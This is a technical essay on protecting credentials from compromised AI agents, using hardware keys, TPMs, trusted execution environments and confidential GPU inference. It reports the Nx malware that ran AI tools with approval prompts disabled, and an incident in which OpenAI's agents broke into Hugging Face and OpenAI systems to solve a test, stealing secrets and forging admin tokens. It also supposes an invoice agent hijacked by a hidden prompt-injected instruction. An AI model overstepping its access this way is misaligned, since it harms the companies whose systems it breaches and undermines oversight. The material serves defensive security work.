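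A more complicated theft began in August 2025 with Nx, a tool for building software that developers install about six million times a week. Nx publishes its releases through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, attackers exploited a flaw in Nx's automated release process on 24 August to steal a token for publishing packages. The maintainers fixed the flaw but didn't notice the theft, and on 26 August the attackers used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx.

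*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), Nx's own account, says the malicious versions were available for four hours. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis for the company StepSecurity, says just over five. The packages searched each developer's machine for secrets and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. They also tried to use installed AI tools such as Claude and Gemini for the search, and Docker reports that they started these tools with approval prompts turned off. Kurmi calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way.

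Docker also cites GitGuardian's count of 2,349 distinct secrets exposed in 1,079 repositories. More than 1,100 were still valid when GitGuardian analysed them. Docker doesn't say how many the AI tools found, and the malicious script could search by itself, so the tools may have added little. But they had the access the attackers needed, because an agent on a developer's machine can usually read whatever the developer can. Disk encryption didn't protect the secrets because the developers had already unlocked their disks.

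On the night of 26 August, npm revoked all of Nx's publishing tokens, which stopped further malicious releases but did not protect the secrets of Nx's users. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that on 28 August the attackers began using stolen tokens to log in to victims' GitHub accounts and make private repositories public. CNCF TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports at least 6,700 exposed repositories, some of which contained further credentials.

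### The secrets that OpenAI's agents read

According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion, no outsider steered the agents. They were trying to solve a cybersecurity test and broke into other systems to get the answers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026 they collected many of Hugging Face's production credentials, including database passwords, tokens for its messaging platform and a private key for its code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

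On 19 July agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, an episode that OpenAI treats as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. They took service credentials from a compromised machine and used them to read 956 secrets from a cloud secrets management service, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Such services normally encrypt everything they store, but this one returned the secrets because the agents presented valid credentials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so it does not include this episode.

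The agents also stole a signing key. OpenAI ran a package server called Artifactory, which accepted administrator tokens if they carried a valid signature. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that made these signatures and used it to create an administrator token. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing material that the earlier activity had left behind and used it to create a new token. Revoking one forged token would not have helped, because anyone with the key could make another.

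### Rotation and short-lived tokens

The usual advice after such incidents is to replace, or "rotate", secrets often and let them expire quickly. Engineers use "rotation" for two different operations. A company can rotate the key that encrypts its payment token, but this changes only the ciphertext in the vault, so an attacker with a copy of the token is unaffected. To stop him, the company has to rotate the token itself and have the payment provider cancel the old one.

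Replacing the token doesn't remove an attacker who still steers the agent, because the agent's program will fetch the new token from the vault as it fetched the old one. The same is true of tokens that expire automatically. Suppose that an attacker steers the invoice agent for E hours before the company cuts it off, and that he makes r false payments an hour. Just before the end he copies a fresh token with a lifetime of L hours, and nobody cancels it. The number of false payments is then at most:

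```
r × E  +  r × L
```

The first term counts the payments during the intrusion, and the second counts those made afterwards with the stolen copy. With one payment every five minutes and an intrusion of six hours, the numbers are:

| Lifetime of the token | Payments during the intrusion | Most payments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 72 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 72 | 12 |
| 24 hours | 72 | 288 |
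| 90 days | 72 | 25,920 |

A shorter token lifetime greatly reduces the values in the last column but doesn't change those in the middle column. It helps most when the attacker gets only one chance. If a hidden instruction succeeds only once in making the agent send out its token, and the token lasts 15 minutes, the attacker can make three false payments in total.

The calculation assumes that the attacker steals only the token. If he also steals the credential the agent's program uses to log in to the vault, he can fetch new tokens until that credential expires or someone revokes it. In METR's case, the attacker had installed his own login key on the server. Even if the API keys had expired every hour, he could probably have kept returning for new ones until METR shut the server down. METR has since shortened the lifetimes of its credentials, which is sensible but would not necessarily have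 ended this theft early.

Nx no longer keeps a long-lived publishing token that an attacker could steal and use two days later. Instead, npm now accepts Nx's releases based on the release pipeline's identity. An attacker who takes over the pipeline could still try to publish from there, so Nx now also requires a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication, according to Strumpflohner.

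### Narrow permissions and audit logs

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do during the intrusion. If the payment provider allowed the token only two payments an hour, the attacker in the table could make at most 12 false payments in six hours instead of 72. If the provider also paid only registered accounts, he would have to get his own account registered first. But the company can't reduce the permissions below what the agent needs to do its work, so a false invoice that looks like a normal one will still get through.

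The Hugging Face intrusion involved both narrow and broad permissions. One agent obtained temporary credentials belonging to a single Hugging Face server. It could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems refused its attempts to read the secrets of the wider cluster, the group of machines that included the server. Another credential had far too much access because it gave administrator rights on every cluster. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's admission that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere".

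Audit logs help the company find out what happened and can shorten an intrusion if someone reacts to them in time. Hugging Face's record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, according to GitGuardian. Delinea notes that Hugging Face's detection system connected the events correctly but failed to raise the alarm.

OpenAI's timeline for 19 July shows that a response can take hours even when monitoring detects a problem. The company's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of identities at 12:03 UTC. The timeline lists the reading of the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In the two hours and forty minutes between the alert and the reading of the secrets, a compromised program could have renewed a 15-minute token ten times.

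## Security chips that use a key without revealing it

The payment provider could accept a digital signature instead of a token. The company would hold a private key and give the provider the matching public key. For each payment, the company would sign the payee, the amount and a request number, and the provider would check the signature with the public key. A signature is valid only for the request it covers, so an attacker who copies one can't use it to pay someone else. But a program could also copy the private key, unless the company keeps it in a device that signs on request and never reveals the key. Engineers call such a key non-exportable.

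### The hardware root of trust

A non-exportable key is only as safe as the code in the device that holds it. That code often comes from storage that an attacker can rewrite, so an earlier program has to check it, and an even earlier one has to check that program. These checks start at the hardware root of trust, a component whose keys and first instructions the manufacturer builds into the chip.

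*faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes the chain of startup checks in AMD's processors. A small security processor starts before the main cores and runs code from read-only memory. This code loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with a value in the read-only memory. If they match, the security processor uses the key to check the signature on the next program, then runs it. Each processor also has a unique secret, from which the security processor derives encryption keys.

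Nothing checks the root of trust itself, and the manufacturer can't change its read-only code after making the chip. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, exploited mistakes at this level in AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. They ran their own program on the security processor by exploiting a flaw in how the read-only code decrypts firmware. AMD had protected important fuses, which hold permanent data in the chip, against reading but not properly against writing. This let them extract a root secret and forge the reports that a remote verifier relies on. The attack needs full control of the host's software but no physical access, so an agent acting as host administrator could attempt it.

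### Three devices that hold keys

A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a separate appliance or plug-in card that stores cryptographic keys. Banks use them, and cloud companies often keep the top-level keys of their key management services in them.

A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a standard component of PCs and servers, and Windows 11 requires one. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. A firmware TPM, such as AMD's, is a program that runs on a security processor inside the main chip.

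The *secure processor* in a phone or laptop is also part of the main chip or sits beside it. It runs the manufacturer's software and protects the keys that the passcode unlocks.

| Device | What enters | What leaves | What never leaves in readable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM | Requests from authorised programs, with data to sign or decrypt | Signatures, decrypted data, public keys, encrypted backups of keys | Non-exportable private keys |
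| TPM | Hashes of software, PINs, data to sign or seal | Signatures, public keys, encrypted key files, unsealed secrets | Its storage keys and non-exportable private keys |
| Secure processor | Passcode attempts, data to sign or decrypt | Signatures, decrypted data, the result of a passcode check | The chip's unique secret and non-exportable private keys |

A TPM has little memory, so it normally encrypts private keys under its own storage keys and leaves the encrypted files on the disk. Only the same TPM can load them. A company that wants a non-exportable key should have the device generate it. If an administrator creates the key on a server and imports it, a copy may remain on the server.

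The table also shows that a TPM does release some secrets. It can sign without revealing a signing key, but other software can't use a password or a disk key until the TPM releases it. The TPM can make that release depend on which software the machine has started.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one and sends it to the TPM before running it. This hash is a measurement. The TPM combines it with the current value of a register:

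```
new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two strings as before. Software can only add another measurement to the register and can't set it to a value of its choice.

Suppose a server starts its firmware, then a boot loader, then the kernel (the core of the operating system). Their measurements are m_1, m_2 and m_3, and the register starts at zero:

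```
r_1 = H(0   ‖ m_1)      after measuring the firmware
r_2 = H(r_1 ‖ m_2)      after measuring the boot loader
r_3 = H(r_2 ‖ m_3)      after measuring the kernel
```

An attacker now replaces the boot loader. The firmware is still genuine, so it hashes the malicious loader before running it and gets a different measurement, m_2′. The register becomes r_2′ = H(r_1 ‖ m_2′). Once running, the malicious loader can falsify every later measurement. For example, it can alter the kernel and send the TPM the genuine kernel's measurement, m_3. But the register then holds H(r_2′ ‖ m_3), which differs from r_3. To hide the change, the loader would have to find an x such that H(r_2′ ‖ x) = r_3, which takes about 2^256 attempts with SHA-256.

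Measured boot leaves a record of the malicious loader that the loader can't erase, but it doesn't stop the loader from running. The record is reliable only if the code that takes the first measurement records it accurately, which is why that code belongs to the root of trust.

### Sealing a secret to the registers

A TPM can seal a secret, which means encrypting it together with a condition for its release. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, normally seals its key to registers 7 and 11. Register 7 records the settings that determine which boot loaders the machine accepts, and the certificate used to verify the one it ran. Register 11 must still be zero for the TPM to release the key. Once Windows has the key, it extends register 11 so that programs that start later can't unseal it.

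A thief who starts a stolen laptop from his own USB stick should get nothing, because register 7 will have the wrong value. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, got around this protection on a laptop and a desktop with discrete TPMs. They started their own Linux system, then briefly grounded a pin or interrupted the TPM's power, which reset its registers to zero while the computer kept running. They then sent the TPM the measurements of a normal Windows start, most of which they copied from the firmware's own log, and it released the disk key. The attack took less than ten minutes of physical access, and a PIN would have stopped it.

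Even without a reset, the registers may hold the expected values when the software is unsafe. Fakti.bg's *Serious Microsoft Security Breach* describes BitUnlocker, a tool that starts Windows with an old, vulnerable boot loader. Microsoft signed that loader with the same certificate as its newer ones, and register 7 records the certificate rather than the version, so the register doesn't change and the TPM releases the key.

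Sealing also doesn't protect a secret from a program that an attacker takes over after the machine has started. Suppose the invoice company seals its payment token to the registers of the agent's server. The server starts the right kernel and the right agent program, so the TPM releases the token. An hour later the agent reads the invoice with the hidden paragraph. The startup hasn't changed and the TPM has received no new measurements, so the registers hold the same values they would if the agent were working properly. The company could extend a register after the first release, as Windows does, but by then the token is in the program's memory.

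YellowKey, another attack on BitLocker, works in much the same way. iTnews' *USB stick opens Windows BitLocker drives in new zero-day* reports that the TPM unlocks the disk for Microsoft's genuine recovery system, and specially made files on a USB stick then make that system open a command prompt. An outside analyst, Will Dormann, suggested that a PIN prevents this. The attack's anonymous author claims to have an unpublished version that defeats the PIN too.

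### A payment key that the agent can't copy

If the company uses a non-exportable signing key, it doesn't have to release a secret to the agent. The server's TPM generates the key, and the company registers the public half with the payment provider. For each payment, the agent's program sends the TPM a hash of the request and gets a signature back.

An attacker who steers this agent can't extract the key, but he can request signatures for as long as he has access. In the earlier example of a six-hour intrusion, he would still make his 72 false payments. The non-exportable key should prevent the payments he could have made afterwards with a stolen token.

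Cutting off the agent stops later payments only if the attacker can't prepare them in advance. If, for example, the TPM makes one signature a second, he can collect 21,600 signed requests in six hours and submit them from another machine after the company has cut the agent off. To prevent this, the provider can issue a random number for each payment and require the signature to cover it. It can also refuse requests more than a few minutes old.

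The TPM receives only a hash of each payment it signs, and the hash does not show whether the payment is for €50 or €50,000. A separate program, a credential broker, has to check the payee and the amount. Protecting the key with a passphrase adds little security, because the agent's program needs the passphrase to pay invoices at night, and malicious code in that program can use it too.

### Rate limits, touches and screens

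TPMs limit how fast anyone can guess a PIN. Windows allows 32 wrong attempts and then one more every ten minutes, according to Jacob and colleagues. At that rate, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes about 69 days, and trying all six-digit PINs takes 19 years. Phones are often stricter. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple, Google and Samsung make users wait longer after repeated mistakes, and that some phones lock permanently.

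These limits protect against a thief who doesn't know the PIN. They count wrong PIN attempts, not signatures, so they don't slow down an agent that already has permission to use the key. The company would need a limit on successful payments, which the provider can enforce.

Some USB security keys sign only when a person touches them. Software can't imitate the touch, so a compromised agent can't sign a hundred payments while the office is empty. But touching a key doesn't show the person what it will sign. A malicious program can wait until an employee expects to approve a payment to a supplier, then send the key a different request, so that the employee's single touch approves one false payment.

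A device with its own screen can let its owner check a request before the key is used. Hardware wallets, which keep the private keys for cryptocurrency, display details of the transaction they have received and wait for the owner to press a button before signing it. Malicious software on the computer can change what the computer's monitor shows, but not what the device shows. Approval on a trusted display depends on the owner reading the screen and understanding it.

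### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. No AI agent was involved, but the thieves were in the same position as an attacker who steers one, because they had no access to the signing keys and needed authorised users to sign for them.

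Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the method. Bybit kept the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and at least three authorised people had to sign each transaction. They prepared transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet}. The attackers compromised the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and added code to the site that became active only for Bybit. When a signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the code did the following:

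1. It saved a copy of the intended transaction.
2. It replaced the details with those of a malicious transaction.
3. It sent the malicious transaction to the signer's own wallet for signing.
4. It put the original details back next to the new signature, so that the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was one of the signers. In Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*, he says they all saw the correct address on the website.

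Even in its true form, the malicious transaction didn't look like a large payment. It called a function named "transfer" in a program the attackers had written, with an amount of zero. It also set the operation type to 1 instead of 0, which let the attackers' program change the wallet's stored data. The program overwrote the address where the wallet looks up its code. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, and they emptied it.

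The attackers in the Bybit theft needed only signatures, so the private keys could have stayed inside the hardware wallets the whole time. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM), Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis says the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their Ledger device.

Checking the transaction might not have saved them. Rivas and colleagues explain that some hardware wallets can show the fields of such a transaction, while others ask the user to sign without seeing them. On a wallet that shows them, a careful signer could have noticed the changed operation type. But the most important field is a long string of letters and digits that no person can read, and Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same type in January. Requiring three signers added little protection, because all three relied on the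 same website.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers compute the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and compare it byte by byte with the one on the hardware wallet. It also suggests using a simpler wallet program that can only make transfers, so that the hardware wallet could describe each transfer in readable terms.

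Supplier payments are easier to display. A signing device could show the amount, the supplier's name and the account number, so an employee could see if a hidden instruction had redirected the money. But if the invoice itself is false, the screen accurately describes a payment the company doesn't owe. An employee who approves two hundred payments a day will also probably stop reading the details on the screen.

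### Old copies and monotonic counters

Many agents save notes between sessions. The invoice agent might record that it has paid invoice 1047, or that an employee told it to stop paying a certain supplier. Even if the agent's program encrypts these notes with AES-GCM, an attacker who can write to the disk can replace today's file with yesterday's, as Bob could with an old medical record. The agent may then pay invoice 1047 again.

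A monotonic counter lets the program detect this. It is a number in protected hardware that can only go up, and the program uses it as the associated data when it encrypts:

```
save:   encrypt the notes with A = counter + 1, write the file, raise the counter
load:   read the counter, decrypt the file with A = counter
```

If yesterday's file used the number 41 and today's used 42, the counter now stands at 42 and decrypting yesterday's file returns FAIL. The program should keep the previous file until it has raised the counter, in case the machine crashes after writing the new file but before raising the counter.

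The counter's reply also needs protection, because an attacker on the wire between the counter and the computer could send an old value. Replay Protected Monotonic Counters (RPMC), a standard for the flash chips on motherboards, protects the reply. The computer sends the flash chip 12 random bytes, and the chip returns them with the counter's value and an authentication code that both sides can compute from a shared key. The computer can reject an old reply because it contains the wrong random bytes.

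A counter shows that a file is out of date but can't restore the newer version, so an attacker can still destroy the agent's notes. The counter also doesn't protect against the agent itself. If a hidden instruction makes the agent write down a false account number, the program saves the note under the current counter value and later accepts it as fresh.

### faulTPM and later attacks on TPMs

The designers of firmware TPMs had to solve this problem for the TPM's own memory. A firmware TPM has no permanent storage of its own, so it encrypts its state, including its keys and the number of wrong PINs entered so far, and saves it on the motherboard's flash chip.

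In 2023, Jacob and colleagues showed how to decrypt all the data a TPM stores on AMD machines. They disturbed the processor's supply voltage at precise moments to break the security processor's protection, extracted the chip's unique secret, and derived the storage keys from it. The attack takes two to three hours of physical access. It gives the attacker every key in the TPM, including those designed never to leave it, and lets them read sealed secrets without meeting the conditions for release. BitLocker with a PIN kept some protection because the attacker still had to find the PIN, but they could guess as fast as their own computers allowed. With a Linux tool called systemd-cryptenroll, the PIN gave no protection once the TPM was compromised.

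*Hello Again*, published by the same group in November 2026, describes an attack that restores an old TPM state without attacking the encryption. Each time the TPM has counted a few wrong PINs, the attacker restores a copy saved before those attempts. Werling and colleagues first tried this by rewriting the flash chip on nine computers. Seven detected the old copy. The other two, AMD desktops whose flash chips had no replay-protected counter, accepted it.

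On an HP laptop with an AMD processor and such a counter, the researchers placed a small circuit board between the processor and the flash chip. The processor sends a command to raise the counter but never reads it back to confirm the change. The board blocked the command and reported success. The researchers could then try about four PINs a minute at the Windows login screen, or every four-digit PIN in 40 hours.

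A second attack exploited a weakness in Winbond flash chips. A brief drop in voltage made the chip reveal the key that authenticates its counter, usually within about a second, and the researchers could then forge the counter's replies. On an Intel laptop, they tried 34 BitLocker PINs a minute. At that speed, trying every six-digit PIN takes 20 days instead of 19 years, and trying every eight-digit PIN takes about six years.

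Winbond can fully fix its weakness only by changing the chip. AMD can fix its own with new firmware that reads the counter back, as Intel's firmware already does. unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026) reports that AMD published a security bulletin on 17 November and planned to release the firmware between November 2026 and February 2027. Reading the counter back won't help the two desktops that have no counter. Microsoft told the researchers that it would raise the recommended minimum for Windows login PINs from four digits to six.

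All of these attacks require someone to open the computer, which an agent can't do. Errors in the TPM's software are a greater concern with a compromised agent, because a program can exploit them. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* describes one such error in the standard code on which AMD's firmware TPM is based. An ordinary application could send the TPM a malformed command and possibly read data stored inside it.

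AMD disclosed two more errors in August 2026. According to AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, a local attacker with elevated privileges could decrypt data that others had encrypted for that TPM, or falsify the keys it uses to sign reports about the machine. An agent that maintains a server may well have such privileges. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Safety Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists corrected firmware from May 2026 for several processors, but AMD delivers it to computer manufacturers, so owners have to wait for the manufacturer's update.

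## How a trusted execution environment isolates a program from its host

A TPM can keep a signing key away from the rest of the machine, but most of what an agent handles can't stay inside such a chip. The invoice agent's program works on invoices, orders and account numbers as plaintext in the server's memory, which the hypervisor of an ordinary cloud server can read and change. Cloud companies respond to this risk with background checks and access audits. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that these measures restrict the company's staff but don't change the machine.

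A TEE closes this gap by having the processor check accesses to protected memory and encrypt protected data that leaves the chip. AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) uses both measures to create confidential virtual machines, which Google Cloud and AWS rent to customers. Asad and colleagues, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, describe in detail how SEV-SNP works.

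### Encryption at the edge of the chip

When a host starts a confidential virtual machine, or guest, AMD's security processor generates a random AES key for that guest alone. It loads the key into the memory controller, the part of the chip that moves data to and from the memory modules. The hypervisor can't use the connection that carries the key, so even full control of the host's software doesn't reveal it.

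Each guest has a number, which the hardware attaches to every memory access the guest makes. The memory controller uses this number to find the guest's key, then encrypts data written to the memory modules and decrypts data read from them. Inside the chip the data is plaintext, so the guest's programs run at close to normal speed.

AMD's first version, SEV, came out in 2016 and did little more than encrypt each guest's memory. It had two weaknesses. First, whenever a guest paused, the processor saved the guest's registers in plaintext, and registers often hold passwords and keys. AMD's next version encrypted the saved registers too. Second, a hostile hypervisor could swap one piece of a guest's memory for another without decrypting either. This was harder to fix because the hypervisor's job includes deciding which physical memory each guest uses.

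### The table of page owners

Computers manage memory in pages, typically of 4 KB. A guest refers to its pages by guest addresses, and the hypervisor keeps a map from these addresses to physical pages. SEV-SNP leaves the map in the hypervisor's hands but adds a second table, the Reverse Map Table, against which the processor checks it. The table has one 16-byte entry for each physical page, and the most important fields are:

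- the guest that owns the page
- the guest address at which the page belongs
- whether the guest has accepted the page

Two instructions change these fields. The hypervisor uses the first to assign a page to a guest at a particular address, and the hardware always marks the page "not accepted". The guest uses the second to accept the page, which the hypervisor can't do for it.

The guest's first pages need different treatment, because no guest software is running yet to accept them. A launch goes as follows:

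1. The hypervisor asks the security processor to create a guest.
2. The hypervisor supplies the initial pages one at a time. They normally contain the guest's firmware, its kernel, a small set of startup files, the kernel's settings and the initial register values.
3. The security processor adds each page to the guest's measurement.
4. The security processor finalises the measurement, and the guest starts.

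The measurement builds up in the same way as a TPM register, with d as its current value:

```
new d = SHA-384(old d, SHA-384(page contents), guest address, page type, permissions)
```

Changing one byte of a page, loading it at another address or loading the pages in a different order changes the final value. The owner can also sign the expected value in advance, and the security processor then refuses to start a guest whose value doesn't match. Someone elsewhere can check the value through remote attestation.

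The measurement covers only what the hypervisor loads before the guest starts. If the invoice agent's program is on a disk that the guest opens later, someone could replace the program without changing the measurement. To prevent this, the owner can add a hash of the disk's contents to the measured settings and have the kernel check every block it reads against that hash.

### A read, a write and a changed map

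Suppose the invoice agent has stored a supplier's account number at guest address A, which the hypervisor maps to physical page X. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can try to read the page, write to it or replace it.

If he reads page X, he gets ciphertext. Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing*, note that the processor doesn't consult the table for such a read and relies on the encryption alone. (Some newer chips can withhold the ciphertext as well, because changes in it can reveal something about the data.)

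If someone who controls the host tries to write to a page of the agent program's memory, the processor checks who owns the page and blocks the write. Without this check, they could overwrite the encrypted memory with random bytes. Those would decrypt to other random bytes, which the attacker couldn't choose, but in the right place they could crash the program or make it take a wrong branch.

Replacing the page takes more steps:

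1. The attacker assigns another page, Y, to the guest at address A. The hardware marks Y "not accepted".
2. He changes the hypervisor's map so that A leads to Y instead of X.
3. The agent reads address A. The processor follows the map to Y and looks up Y in the table.
4. The owner and the address are correct, but the guest hasn't accepted the page. The processor raises an exception inside the guest and returns no data.

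The guest has already accepted a page at address A, so this exception means the hypervisor has changed the map. The guest should shut down or switch to a safe state. If it accepted Y instead, both pages would have valid entries for A, and the attacker could switch between them from one read to the next.

The host could also try to map address A to a page that the guest has accepted for address B, but this fails because the table's entry for that page contains B. The host can't put old ciphertext back into page X either, because the processor blocks the write. It would first have to take the page away from the guest, and when it assigned the page again, the hardware would mark it "not accepted". A network card or disk controller can write to memory without going through the main cores, so a separate unit checks those accesses against the same table.

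AMD's SEV-SNP guarantees that a guest virtual machine reading one of its private pages gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception. This guarantee holds only if the table recording who owns each page is correct, and AMD has fixed a bug that could have let a hypervisor rewrite that table.

### What the host still controls

A confidential virtual machine still needs its host for processor time, disk access and network traffic. It exchanges data with the host through shared memory pages, which it leaves readable to the host. It has to encrypt anything confidential before copying it there, so it still needs disk encryption for its files and encrypted connections for its messages. It also has to treat any data it receives from the host as possibly false.

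The host can pause the guest or switch it off at any time. It can also see when the guest uses the disk or the network, and which memory pages it accesses, though not what they contain. Suppose a maintenance agent with administrator rights on the host turns against the company. It could stop all supplier payments by shutting down the invoice agent's virtual machine, but SEV-SNP should prevent it from reading the payment token in that machine's memory.

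AMD's design reduces the number of parties the company must trust, but it makes the company depend heavily on AMD's chips, firmware and handling of the root keys. The company must also trust whoever physically holds the server not to attack the hardware with special equipment. In a public cloud, that is usually the provider whose hypervisor the design treats as hostile.

### Other platforms

Other TEEs have the boundary in different places. The table below relies on comparisons by Forough and colleagues, by Bertani and colleagues, and in *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). For AWS Nitro Enclaves, it relies on *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI company Anthropic. All the platforms also require trust in the code that runs inside the TEE.

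| Platform | What it encloses | What the user must trust besides the enclosed code | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD's chip and security processor | Hypervisor, host operating system, other virtual machines |
| Intel SGX | Part of an application, or all of it with a small supporting library | Intel's chip and its firmware | Operating system, hypervisor, the rest of the application |
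| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel's chip and the signed Intel software that manages these machines | Hypervisor, host operating system, the host's startup firmware |
| Arm TrustZone | A "secure world" for small programs, mostly on phones and embedded devices | The chip and the device maker's secure operating system | The ordinary operating system and its apps |
| Arm CCA | A "realm", usually a whole virtual machine | The chip and its firmware | Hypervisor, ordinary operating system, TrustZone's secure world |
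| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate virtual machine with a single channel to the machine that launched it | AWS, which designs the isolating system and operates it | The launching machine, including its operating system and administrators |

With Nitro Enclaves, AWS supplies both the hardware and the software, whereas SEV-SNP and TDX let a cloud customer rely on a chip maker instead of the cloud company's own software. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS designed Nitro to give its operators no access and promises this in its service terms. They add that outsiders find such controls difficult to verify, though a third party has reviewed these. An agent that gains administrator rights on the customer's own server is still outside the enclave, and that may be the threat the customer cares about most.

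Platforms also differ in how well they let protected programs share data. Two agents might use one copy of a language model to save memory. SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine under its own key, so two virtual machines can't share a confidential page. Forough and colleagues describe CAEC, a research system on Arm CCA that lets realms share confidential pages once they have checked each other. It reduced the memory that two realms needed for a shared model by 17 to 28%.

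### Extending the boundary to the GPU

Large language models normally run on GPUs, which are separate devices with their own memory. If only the main processor had a TEE, the model's weights and every prompt would go to the GPU in plaintext, and the host could read them.

NVIDIA added a TEE to its GPUs in 2023 with the Hopper generation, which *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes as the first GPU family to have one. The H100, a Hopper GPU, works with a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's driver runs inside that machine and first establishes a shared secret with a control processor on the GPU. The driver then encrypts data and commands with AES-GCM and places the ciphertext in a buffer outside the virtual machine's protected memory. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks and decrypts it, and keeps the plaintext in a protected region of its own memory. Results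 return the same way.

The GPU needs a TEE on the main processor because the driver handles the data before encrypting it. On an ordinary server, a host administrator could read the plaintext and the shared secret from the driver's memory, so encrypting the connection to the GPU wouldn't protect the data from them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe an arrangement without a second TEE, in which only the accelerator has the decryption key and the main processor passes on ciphertext that it can't read. That could suit a service that only answers prompts, but an agent's program has to read the model's output in plaintext to carry out tool calls, and it would still do so on the main processor.

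The driver also adds to the code that the user has to trust. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) warns that the driver's position on the processor side may give attackers a new way in.

The H100 GPU has weaker protection than the processor beside it. Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory and that NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is unprotected. Confidential H100s therefore have to exchange encrypted data through the host, which is much slower. Chrapek and colleagues write that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and NVLink, but they couldn't test it.

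### What GPU protection costs

Forough and colleagues cite throughput losses of 4 to 8% on the H100, a figure that comes from Chrapek and colleagues. Chrapek's team ran Llama2 7B, a small model by current standards, on a single H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud and compared it with a similar Azure machine without confidential mode. The loss was 7.5% at worst and fell to 4.4% as they processed more requests together and used longer inputs. Confidential mode adds a roughly fixed delay to each GPU command, which matters less when the GPU computes for longer between commands. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

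These tests loaded one model and kept it on the GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 that switched between several models, so the driver had to encrypt a whole model at every change. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%.

The best figures for Blackwell come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the result. They ran each test with and without confidential mode on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput. For example, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, because more GPUs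 exchange more encrypted data. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%. Standard software with its usual settings lost 30 to 40% in some tests.

Asad and Grunseid traced much of the higher loss to the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Without confidential mode a command took 3.45 microseconds, and with it 15.7. They then built a test program that imitates a language model producing text and sends about 181 commands at each step:

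| How the program sends commands | Without confidential mode | With confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs per step | 6,358 µs per step | 2.41 |
| Bundled in advance | 2,500 µs per step | 2,589 µs per step | 1.04 |

Bundling the commands removed nearly all of the extra time, so a company that sees a 35% loss should check its software before buying more GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid also found high losses when a model read a lot of text and wrote little, especially across several GPUs. Many agents work this way. The invoice agent may read a long email and its attachments and then produce one short tool call, so its losses could be well above 3%. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure agents, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

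### Confidential inference services

In a confidential inference service, a model runs inside a TEE on someone else's computers. The customer wants to keep prompts and answers private, and the model's owner may want to hide the weights from the company that runs the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper describes how to build such a service, though it doesn't describe a product that Anthropic operates. In their design, the request passes through these steps:

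1. The TEE sends the customer an attestation report that contains a public key.
2. The customer's software checks the report and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it.
3. Ordinary programs on the host carry the ciphertext into the TEE.
4. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the customer.

The weights are in ordinary cloud storage, also encrypted. A key management service gives their key to the TEE after checking another attestation report.

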